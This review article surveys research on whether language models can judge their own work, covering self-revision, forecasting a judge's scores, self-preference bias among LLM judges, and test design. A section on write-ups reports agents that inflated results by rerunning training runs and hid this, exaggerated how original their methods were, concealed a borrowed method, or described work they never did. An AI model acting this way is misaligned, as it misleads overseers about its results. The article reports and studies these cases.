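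A simple precaution is to save every version and choose among them at the end, as in best-of-n. This protects a good early version from later edits if the evaluator can recognise it. But Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, report that the checker's scores can keep rising while accuracy stays the same when a model repeatedly checks and revises its reasoning. An agent that relied on those scores would keep the latest version and have no reason to stop revising.

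Revision works better when the checks produce new evidence. In another experiment by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna worked on tasks while other copies of the model tested its claims and reported any counterexamples. On Terminal-Bench and a set of mathematics problems, if the agent tried to finish without a completed check, the system sent it back to work, up to three times. The agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 63 when it worked alone. It solved 16 tasks it had failed alone and failed six it had solved alone.

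On one mathematics problem, the agent's first answer differed from the correct value by only about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for an ordinary numerical calculation to detect. The checker used algebra to show that the answer was wrong, and the agent corrected it. Without the checker, the agent had submitted the same wrong answer.

The checks made the work take about ten times as long, and the researchers did not give the unassisted agent the same amount of computing for further attempts. Their results therefore don't show whether checking and revising is better than starting over several times and choosing the best attempt.

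## Can a model predict how its open-ended work will be rated?

Essays and research plans have no answer key, so researchers usually study self-evaluation on such work by asking the model to predict the scores that an outside judge, normally another language model, will give its answer. They then compare the prediction with the judge's actual scores.

A model may predict its ratings accurately without being able to recognise good work. A student who notices that a teacher rewards long essays can predict the marks without knowing which essays are good. A student can also know that an essay is weak and hand it in anyway. Predicting ratings, recognising quality and acting on that judgment are separate abilities, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

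### Training a model to forecast a judge's scores

In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that its developers had not yet trained as an assistant. The model answers a request, then forecasts, in whole numbers from 0 to 9, the scores that GPT-5.4 will give the answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 sees the answer without the forecasts. A high score is good for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, while the scores for complexity and verbosity only describe the answer.

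The researchers' method, Self-Evaluation Elicitation, alternates two phases of training. The first is reinforcement learning with GRPO. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, with forecasts, and each one earns a reward:

reward = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × (1 − average error / 9)²

Quality is the judge's average score for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, divided by 9. The average error is the typical gap between the forecast and the judge's score across all five attributes. If the forecast is missing or garbled, the reward is −1, however good the answer is.

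In the second phase, the researchers take answers from the first phase and replace the model's forecasts with the judge's real scores. They train the model only on writing those scores, so it doesn't learn to imitate the answers. Most of the scores are middling, so the researchers make sure to include enough answers with high or low scores, which are rare.

They repeated the two phases 15 times with the same 160 prompts. That is very few prompts, but the judge scored eight answers to each one in every round, about 19,000 in total. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model with only the first phase, on about 5,000 prompts. The table shows how closely the forecasts agreed with the judge on three sets of open-ended requests.

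| Benchmark | Before training | First phase only, 5,000 prompts | Both phases, 160 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.702 | 0.716 | 0.746 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.517 | 0.547 | 0.609 |
| WildBench | 0.504 | 0.541 | 0.609 |

This measure is the last part of the reward formula, (1 − average error / 9)². Zhang and colleagues call it calibration, but it involves no probabilities, so "agreement" is a better name here.

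The trained model's answers also improved a little. GPT-5.4 preferred them to the untrained model's answers 52% to 59% of the time, depending on the benchmark. But a model's forecasts can improve even when its answers get worse. When the researchers left out the reinforcement learning, the forecasts' agreement with the judge on Arena-Hard still reached 0.606, while the quality of the answers fell from 0.568 before any training to 0.472.

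### What an agreement of 0.6 means

A forecast that is off by one point on average scores 0.79, and one that is off by two points scores 0.605. The trained model's forecasts on Arena-Hard and WildBench were therefore off by about two points on a scale from 0 to 9, down from about two and a half before training. On AlpacaEval, the average error fell from about 1.5 points to 1.2.

Zhang and colleagues squared the term to penalize large errors more and discourage the model from always forecasting near the judge's average. But with the square, each extra point of error lowers the forecast's score slightly less than the one before, by 0.21 for the first point and 0.19 for the second. A forecast near the average can still score well. Even if the judge's scores were spread evenly from 2 to 8, always guessing 5 would be off by 1.7 points on average and score about 0.66, higher than the trained model's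 0.609. A constant guess would do worse if the judge mostly gave very high and very low scores. The paper has no constant-guess baseline, so we can't tell how much of the agreement comes from judging individual answers.

The paper's title refers to the untrained model, which the researchers describe as predicting the judge well above chance. The evidence for this is weak on two of the three benchmarks, where the untrained model scored 0.517 and 0.504. Guessing whole numbers at random would score about 0.53 if the judge gave every attribute a 5, and about 0.44 if it gave every attribute a 7. The model's 0.702 on AlpacaEval is clearly better than random guessing, but the judge's quality scores there averaged about 7, so a model that usually guessed 7 or 8 for those attributes would also do well.

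The paper prints two examples in full, and the untrained model forecast the same five scores in both: 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2. In one, the model wrongly described the AK-47 as a bullpup rifle, a design with the magazine behind the trigger, and the judge gave the answer 2 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness. In the other, the model suggested clearing browser cookies to fix a crash in Anki, a desktop flashcard program, and the judge gave the answer 2 for both.

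After training, the model's forecasts did vary with the answer. For a good answer about the AK-47, it forecast 8 for both helpfulness and correctness, and the judge gave 8 and 9. For a mediocre answer about Anki, it forecast 5 for both, and the judge gave 5 and 4. Zhang and colleagues also found that the forecasts matched the judge's scores about as well when those scores were low, middling or high, which would not happen if the model always guessed the middle. The evidence that the model really evaluates its own answers is therefore stronger after training than before.

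None of this shows whether a model can rank its own answers to the same request. Its forecasts could agree well with the ratings because it recognises which requests it handles badly, as GPT-5 did in Landesberg's test. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the forecasts to choose among several answers, but leave testing to future work.

### Do the forecasts match other judges?

The model might have learned GPT-5.4's quirks, so the researchers had two other judges score the same answers. On WildBench, agreement with Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.430 before training to 0.564 after, and agreement with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 0.524 to 0.620. Agreement with both judges also improved on the other benchmarks. A larger model from another family, Llama-3-8B-Base, showed the same pattern.

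These results suggest that the model learned something the three judges have in common. It may be partly a sense of quality and partly how harshly language models tend to score a small model's answers. Judges can also share errors, and no people rated the answers. The researchers trained each version only once, so the size of the improvement could vary from run to run.

### Forecasting a grade before answering

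In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict, before writing an answer, what grade it would get. If a small model on a phone could do this, it could answer the easy questions itself and pass the hard ones to a larger model.

The researchers tested 11 models with 0.9 billion to 120 billion parameters on medical diagnosis, factual trivia, competition mathematics, scientific programming and university exam questions. Each model predicted whether a judge, Llama 3.3 70B, would grade its answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The judge was given the correct answers when the datasets included them, so many grades depended partly on an answer key.

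Without help, the smaller models were typically no better than random guessing. Models trained to reason often did better, but accuracy varied widely between subjects. The researchers then added a report card to the prompt, listing the model's most common grade in each subject. This raised accuracy by up to 55 percentage points, averaged over the five subjects. Fine-tuning a model on its past grades had a similar effect, though it varied greatly between models. It raised average accuracy by 52 points for Llama 3.2 1B and by 7 for Llama 3.1 8B, and lowered it by 2 for MobileLLM 0.9B.

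A model can use a report card to predict its grades without assessing itself. Suppose a small model is graded "bad" on nine out of ten competition mathematics problems. If its report card lists "bad" for mathematics, it can predict its grade correctly 90% of the time by recognising that a problem is mathematical. Ashley and colleagues note that forecasts were most accurate for the smaller models, whose grades varied least.

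That may be enough to decide which questions to pass to a larger model, though the researchers did not test a complete system that does this. Like Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), such a forecast can't help a model choose among several answers to the same question.

### Predicting a measured result

A judge's score is an opinion, but researchers can measure the results of some open-ended choices, such as which experiment to run. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), models predicted how well ideas would work before anyone knew the outcome.

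The ideas were changes to working programs for eight past machine learning competitions, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs or estimating taxi fares. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed 288 changes and carried them out. For half of these, they were told to propose a plausible change that would make the program worse, so that the set would include plenty of failures. Five models then saw each program, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score.

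Since the competitions use different scales, the researchers measured each change in units of the standard deviation (σ) of all changes on the same task. R² is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes, so it is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are perfectly correlated.

| Model | R² | Predicted the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
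| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

Bansal and colleagues also use these figures to calculate how well a model would choose from a long list of ideas. If predictions and results follow a normal distribution, the model's top-ranked idea achieves, on average, √R² of the best idea's gain over an average idea. That is 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3. These percentages could be lower for a list of serious proposals, because half of the ideas in this test came from a request for ideas that would fail, and some of those may have been easy to spot.

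One competition was to predict which requests for a free pizza would succeed. Fable 5.1 suggested adding a column that records whether the giver's username is known, which reveals much of the answer because only a successful request has a giver. Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2.96σ, close to the actual 2.75σ, while Kimi K3 predicted a decline. Opus did much worse on an idea for the dog breed task, which was multiplying by ten a setting that keeps a model's weights small. It predicted a decline of 1.29σ, but the score improved by 1.00σ. Opus's R² was 0.94 on detecting toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds.

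The paper concludes that all five models underestimate large changes. For example, when a change improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2σ on average. But this would happen even with sensible predictions, because the largest results are partly due to luck, which nobody can foresee. The paper's figures also imply that when Opus predicted a change of 1σ, the actual change averaged about 0.8σ, so its predictions were slightly too large rather than too small.

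Bansal and colleagues found no sign of self-preference. They compared each model's predictions for its own ideas with the other four models' predictions for the same ideas, after adjusting for how optimistic each model generally was. On average, models rated their own ideas 0.01σ higher than the others did, with a 95% interval from −0.06σ to 0.08σ. The result may not apply to models that grade essays, because the predictors did not see where an idea came from and were forecasting a number instead of giving an opinion.

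This experiment is better evidence that models can recognise quality than a forecast of another model's opinion is, because the results don't depend on anyone's taste. But it covers only eight small tasks, and the researchers ran each idea only once, so some of the measured changes are noise that no model could have predicted.

### Research agents that reviewed their own papers

Predicting one result takes a single judgment, but in a research project a model has to keep judging its work and changing course for days. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing for experiments. One of each original paper's authors then graded the agent's version on a six-point scale. One version got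 a 2 (reject) and the other a 1 (strong reject).

The agents could ask for a review from another copy of the model, which was given only the finished paper and a conference's review form. Over about 15 rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended accepting a paper. It also raised many of the same objections as the human experts. In one paper, about the personas that language models adopt, both the expert and the reviewer objected that the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. In the other, about detecting when new data differ from the data a model usually receives, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Both the expert and the reviewer objected to generalizing from so few signals.

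The reviewer was too lenient, though. It usually recommended a "weak reject" for papers that the experts considered clear rejections. It also listed the most serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave both about equal weight.

Kirgis and colleagues note that they can't tell whether the reviewer recognised bad research or just rejected everything, since both papers were bad. The overlap in specific objections suggests some discernment, but a reviewer that raises enough objections will share some with an expert. A clearer test would also include good papers, such as those the human researchers wrote on the same questions.

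Even when the reviews were right, the agents made poor use of them. They mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started over. After 14 hours, the agent working on changes in data had rejected all six of its initial approaches. With 110 hours left before its original deadline, it settled on a paper about why nothing had worked and never tried a fundamentally different approach. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected its work again. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

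There are several possible explanations. The agents had to submit a paper and could not give up, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. Kirgis and colleagues think harsher reviews might have led the agents to change course. The agents also gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that recommended accepting early drafts, although every other reviewer was more critical. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw many of the same problems. But this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, so not all agents leave money unspent.

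### Write-ups that overstate results

People often have to rely on a model's own account of its work, which is a form of self-evaluation. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on research questions from scientists at US national laboratories, who also set conditions that a good paper would have to meet. None of the agents' 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. These failures alone don't show whether the agents knew their papers were wrong.

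*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way to train language models. Epoch compared their methods with one from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. After adjusting for the slower training it caused, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Fable's method brought no improvement.

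Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. Suppose a new method has no effect, and scores vary randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will then score about 1.5 points above average by luck, and someone who sees only that run may think the method works. Best-of-n sampling relies on the same arithmetic, but the answer it selects really is better.

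The models' transcripts show that both recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model with higher scores. In its write-up, Fable mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measurements, while Sol did not mention them. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, the models did not give the reader all the information they had about the quality of their results.

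Kirgis and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in their agents' records and found no significant cases. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Some helper agents misreported results, but the main agent had been told to check their work and caught all five cases before the final draft. Overstatement is therefore not inevitable, but the two tests used different goals, models and instructions, so it is hard to say why their results differed.

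Both of Epoch AI's agents also exaggerated how original their methods were, as did a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. Its training data probably included the human researchers' paper, and it got the highest score by partly rebuilding their method. It had searched the code it was given for the method's name, but its write-up did not mention the method.

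## Do models favour their own answers?

Models that overstate their results may be poor judges of any work, or they may be especially generous to their own. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. A judge without this bias may still usually pick its own answers, because they are better or because it is guessing about a question it can't solve. Researchers have tried several ways to rule out these explanations, and the measured bias usually shrinks when they do.

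### Comparing judges of the same answer

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. Overall, the eight models put Claude Opus 5's answers first 69% of the time, far more often than any other model's. Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, which may partly reflect their quality rather than self-preference.

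To remove the effect of quality, the researchers compare how different judges rank the same answer:

answer rank bias = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it)

Rank 1 is the best, so if the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2.

| Judge | Competing answers it ranked below its own | Average rank of its answers (all judges) | Answer rank bias |
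|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 4.30 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 3.37 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 3.92 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.89 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 6.52 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.62 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 4.39 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.99 | +0.32 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The other judges already placed Opus 5's answers about second, so its bias could hardly be larger. The two Qwen models rarely ranked their own answers near the top, so someone looking only at their win rates would see no bias.

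A judge that disagrees with the others could be right, but the eight judges can't all be right about their own answers. On average, they ranked their own answers between third and fourth out of eight. If they were all right, the average would be 4.5. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers for Ansari and colleagues, so we don't yet know which judges are most accurate.

The bias was about the same (+1.26 places) when judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions without a list of criteria. It was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, when the models judged simulated patient consultations.

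A model can score its own answers lower than other judges do and still rank them higher. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them more than two places higher. This can happen when a judge is strict and gives other models' answers even lower scores than its own.

### When the judge is guessing

A common test for self-preference uses questions that the judge got wrong and another model got right, and measures how often the judge picks its own answer. But a judge that can't solve the question may pick at random, and would then choose its own wrong answer half the time without favouring itself.

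Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, correct for this by running the comparison twice. The judge first compares its own wrong answer with a right one. The researchers then replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and ask again:

self-preference = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

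If the two probabilities are 50% and 48%, self-preference can account for only two percentage points. The other 48 come from the judge's difficulty with the question.

On MATH500, a set of competition problems, 11 judges gave their own wrong answers an average probability of about 39%. After the correction, about two percentage points were left. The reduction averaged 98.76% per judge but varied widely between judges. Several then favoured the other model's wrong answer, which counts as a reduction of more than 100% and offsets the bias that remained in others in the average. Qwen2.5 72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 20 percentage points, though it had only 20 such answers.

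The correction left more of the bias on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The average bias fell from about 49% to seven percentage points, but seven of the 11 judges still had a statistically significant bias. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest, at 23 points. Across all their experiments, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant after the correction.

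Guessing could also explain part of the medical results. A judge that ranked answers at random would place its own in the middle on average. For Qwen 3.8 27B, this would look like self-preference, because the other judges placed its answers near the bottom. Guessing can't explain Opus 5's bias, because random ranking would have placed its answers lower than the other judges did.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

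Another approach is to have judges choose between answers that are equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 20 models to 100 prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer out of ten. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points.

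Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models. The model saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a vote for its own answer only if it chose that answer both times. They subtracted a baseline, which was how often the model chose a given answer both times when it had written neither answer.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%, a bias of +31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, compared with a baseline of 42%, a bias of −23 points.

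Some of these judges were too unreliable for the result to mean much. Seven of the 20 failed a basic test, which required picking the better answer at least 80% of the time when the scores differed by 2.5 points or more. One of them, Llama 3.2 3B, almost never chose the same answer again when the order of the two answers was swapped, so its bias of about zero doesn't show that it was fair. Of the 13 judges that passed, six favoured their own answers, five favoured others' and two had no clear bias.

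The baseline also can't show whether other judges like LongCat's answers, because it only measures how consistently LongCat chooses between other models' answers. If every judge chose LongCat's answers 74% of the time, LongCat would get the same bias score just for sharing their taste. Ansari and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing several judges of the same answer.

### Errors that a program can check

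When a program can check the answers, researchers don't need other models to decide which ones are good. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge whether answers met individual requirements. Some were instructions such as "no commas", and others were tests that a computer program had to pass. The researchers looked only at requirements that an answer had failed:

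bias ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

On programming problems, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failures but only 1.9% of those by unrelated models, a ratio of 20, where 1 would mean no self-preference. One possible reason is that a strong model makes subtler mistakes, which are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one other strong model at a time, using only tests that both had failed, the ratio was between 5 and 12. Difficulty therefore seems to explain only part of the bias.

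GPT-5 was an extreme case. On the simple instructions, only two of the 12 judges had a statistically significant bias towards their own answers. On a medical benchmark with more subjective requirements, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than the reference scores from a panel of five judges, after adjusting for its general leniency. Llama 4 Maverick was stricter with its own answers than with others' (a ratio of 0.71).

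Using several judges helped. When five models from different developers voted on the programming tests, the ratio for GPT-5's answers fell from 20 to about 4.

### A taste that models share

Models may also prefer model-written text in general, including text they didn't write themselves. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five models then chose between each description and one written by a person. All five, including GPT-4 itself, chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them only 36% of the time.

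Żatuchin separates these preferences with a simple formula:

share choosing the model's text = average + appeal of the writer + chooser's taste for model text + γ

The last term, γ, applies only when the model choosing also wrote the text, so it measures any extra preference for the model's own text. For product descriptions, models chose their own text over human text 78.8% of the time, and other models' text over human text 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of text, γ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so the data don't show a clear extra preference for the model's own text.

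The experiment was large enough that it would very probably have detected a γ of five points, but it could have missed a smaller one. It used only models from 2024 or earlier, and had them choose between short descriptions rather than grade answers. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and acknowledges that the question bears on that business.

### What might cause the bias

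One proposed cause is that judges favour text they find predictable, as their own text usually is. If this were the whole explanation, a judge would treat equally predictable answers alike, whichever model wrote them. Pombal and colleagues tested this with nine judges, using the quarter of answers that each judge found most predictable. For these answers, the bias ratio was still 1.48 on programming problems, but only 1.03 on the medical benchmark and 0.94 on simple instructions. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers for a reliable comparison.

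However, the style of the answers seems to influence self-preference, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found. According to Żatuchin's summary of the paper, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced the bias by a third to a half.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in wording by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences. The models then judged their own and one another's selections without knowing who had made them. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the other models' selections on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The researchers excluded two judges whose scores varied too little, with at least 81% on two neighbouring points of the scale. After adjusting for the quality of the selections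 and the strictness of the judges, they found no overall self-preference among the remaining eight.

The models did have recognisable habits. About half the time, a simple program could identify which of the ten had made a given selection. Chae and colleagues therefore argue that familiarity is not an important cause of models favouring their own answers, since a model's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. However, all the selections used sentences from the same list, so the experiment is evidence against a preference for familiar choices but not against a preference for familiar wording.

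A second possible cause is self-recognition, where a judge identifies its own answer and favours it. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges which answers they had written. On programming problems, the bias ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own answers that they recognised and 0.72 for those they did not. This doesn't prove that recognition causes the bias, because a judge might be more likely to claim an answer it already considers good.

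Chae and colleagues tested the effect of authorship by labelling selections as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The same selection scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, whether or not the label was true. The real author made no detectable difference. But when the models judged research proposals, the "own" label raised the scores for novelty and lowered those for feasibility.

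By contrast, when Ansari and colleagues showed judges the name of the model behind each answer, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. This may be because a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" is a weaker cue than "your own", since a model may not identify the name as its own. The names of the other models may also affect the rankings. Most of the bias in the medical study appeared without labels, so it must come from something in the answers. The cause could be their style, or the judge could identify its own answers without being told.

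The third explanation is shared errors. If a model has the wrong date for an event, it may give that date in an answer and then accept it when judging. It would accept the same date from any other author, so this isn't favouritism, but it still inflates the model's scores for its own work. Different models can also miss the same errors. Pombal and colleagues found that, on requirements all 12 models had failed, judges from five developers tended to mark the same failures as passes.

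Shared errors don't explain all of the bias either. Roytburg and colleagues repeated their test using only cases where the other model had given the same wrong answer as the judge. If the judge favoured its own answer only because it made the same error when judging, it should have favoured both versions equally. The results were consistent with the main test, though less precise, which suggests that some of the remaining bias depends on how the answer is written or explained.

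### Ranking answers by the same author

All these studies compare a model's answers with someone else's. When a model ranks only its own answers, self-preference may not matter. If a judge adds two points to each of its own answers, their order and quantile scores relative to one another stay the same. The extra points would still matter when the model compares its answer with someone else's, or decides whether its answer is good enough to use.

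A bias that is stronger for some of a model's answers than for others can change their order. In the bakery example, suppose the judge favours familiar names by adding 1.5 points for every ten percentage points of a name's frequency. "Sweet Delights", which the model gives 40% of the time, rises from 4 to 10 points and overtakes "Second Rise", which rises only from 9 to 9.75. The estimated quantile score of "Flour & Salt" falls from 95% to 25%, because the two most common names now score higher. A model with this bias would keep choosing its most common answers.

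Length could have a similar effect, but the evidence is mixed. On programming problems, Pombal and colleagues found a bias ratio of 0.90 for the shortest quarter of each judge's own answers and 5.32 for the longest quarter. In the medical study, judges showed less self-preference when their own answers were longer than usual, but more when the consultations were longer. Longer answers also ranked higher whoever wrote them, so a judge might favour the longest of its own answers without any self-preference.

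Shared errors are probably a bigger problem. Suppose eight of a model's ten answers give the wrong date and two give the right one. If the model makes the same error when judging, it will rank the eight above the two, and hiding the author's identity won't help. Lu and colleagues' results on checking other models' work suggest that a judge from another developer might catch the mistake.

None of these studies had judges rank several answers by the same model to the same prompt, so they don't show how much self-preference distorts such rankings. But self-preference doesn't always prevent useful rankings, since the Llama model that Manvi and colleagues trained chose well among its own answers.

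## Why is this ability hard to test?

To test whether a model can rank its own answers, researchers need several of its answers to each prompt and a reliable ranking of them from another source. Many tests use only one answer per prompt, and on open-ended tasks nobody has a fully reliable ranking.

### The difficulty shortcut

A model can appear to judge its answers well when it only recognises which prompts are hard. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two questions that a model answers ten times each. An evaluator scores every answer to the easy question 1 and every answer to the hard question 0.

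| Question | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score of every answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hard | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both together | 10 | 10 | 1 or 0 | 0.9 |

There are 100 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer scores higher in 81 of them, where it belongs to the easy question and the wrong answer belongs to the hard one. The scores tie in 18 pairs, and the wrong answer scores higher in one. With half credit for ties, the AUROC is 0.9. Yet the scores can't help anyone find the one right answer to the hard question, because every answer to that question has the same score.

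Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in five real models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. As the evaluator, they used the model's certainty, measured as the gap between the logits of the most likely and 20th most likely tokens, averaged over the answer. When they compared right and wrong answers to different questions, the right answer had the higher certainty 80% of the time, but when the answers were to the same question, it did so only 58% of the time. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the figure for different questions, because about 99% of the pairs were of that kind. This imbalance is hard to avoid, since in a test with 100 questions and the same number of answers to each, at most one pair in 100 compares answers to the same question.

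Good calibration doesn't rule out the shortcut either. A model that states its exact success rate on each question is perfectly calibrated, but it gives all its answers to that question the same score. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of getting a confidence score from nine models on four reasoning benchmarks.

| Source of the score | Calibration error | Right answer scored higher than a wrong one to the same question | Answers saved |
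|---|---|---|---|
| The model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| The model states a number from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The last column comes from a vote among ten answers in which more confident answers count for more. With P(True) as the weight, this vote was as accurate as an ordinary majority vote among 18.6 answers. The best-calibrated confidence score gave the smallest reduction in the number of answers needed.

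*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) found that, like P(IK), a simple predictor can forecast from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly. The predictor was trained on trivia and used the model's internal activity before the model wrote anything. It also worked on other sets of knowledge questions and did better than the model's stated confidence. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) also estimates a question's difficulty from internal activity. If a test has one answer per question, a high score may reflect only an estimate of how hard the question is.

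One partial check is to ask for the model's confidence both before and after it answers. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence had an AUROC of 0.500, no better than chance, before it worked on mathematics problems, and 0.791 afterwards. Working on the problems gave the model new information, but some of that information may have been about how hard the problems were. A student who struggles with a problem learns that it is hard, which would lower her confidence in any answer she gave.

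Ranking answers to the same prompt removes the shortcut of scoring by the prompt alone, because such a score is the same for every answer and so ranks them no better than chance. Quantile scores also remove this shortcut if ties count as half a win. If ties count as full wins, as they did when Manvi and colleagues trained their Llama model, a model could still predict its scores fairly well by recognising prompts where its answers are alike.

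Testing this ability requires prompts on which a model's answers differ in quality. Zhou and colleagues had to leave out a third of their combinations of model and question because the answers were all right or all wrong. Including them had also made the shortcut look stronger. Without them, a measure of how well certainty ordered the questions by difficulty fell from 0.740 to 0.666, where 0.5 is chance.

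Recognising difficulty still helps in deciding how much computing to use on a question. Zhou and colleagues used certainty early in each answer to decide how many answers to generate, and certainty near the end to weight the votes. Compared with a majority vote among 256 answers, this used 82% fewer tokens, and accuracy rose from 78.7% to 79.5%. Most of the information about a question's difficulty came early in the answer, while information about whether that answer was right was weaker and came mostly near the end.

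### Models' answers are alike

Open-ended tasks have no answer key. Comparing an answer with a reference answer doesn't work well either, because two good retirement speeches, for example, may share hardly any words. Researchers therefore ask people which answers are better, but people find this hard when the answers are similar.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar models' answers are. They had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests, taken from real conversations with chatbots, 50 times each. A program converted each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings got similar numbers. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between the model's own answers was above 0.8. Randomly paired answers to different requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but this isn't a fair baseline because those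 answers also differed in topic.

Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models produced 1,250 answers that fell into two main groups, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success. A sampling method designed to produce more variety reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

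If a model writes 16 speeches that differ mainly in phrasing, their quality may differ only slightly, and a test has to measure these small differences. Replacing some of the speeches with deliberately bad ones would make the test easier to grade, but the test would no longer show whether the model can rank the answers it really gives. Similar answers are not always close in quality, though, since one wrong number can ruin a report.

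To compare models' scores with people's, Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments on answers to just 50 prompts. For each prompt, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs of answers. The researchers then scored the same answers using six reward models, four language-model judges and the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to them. All three kinds of score correlated less well with the average human rating when the answers were similarly good or when people disagreed about them.

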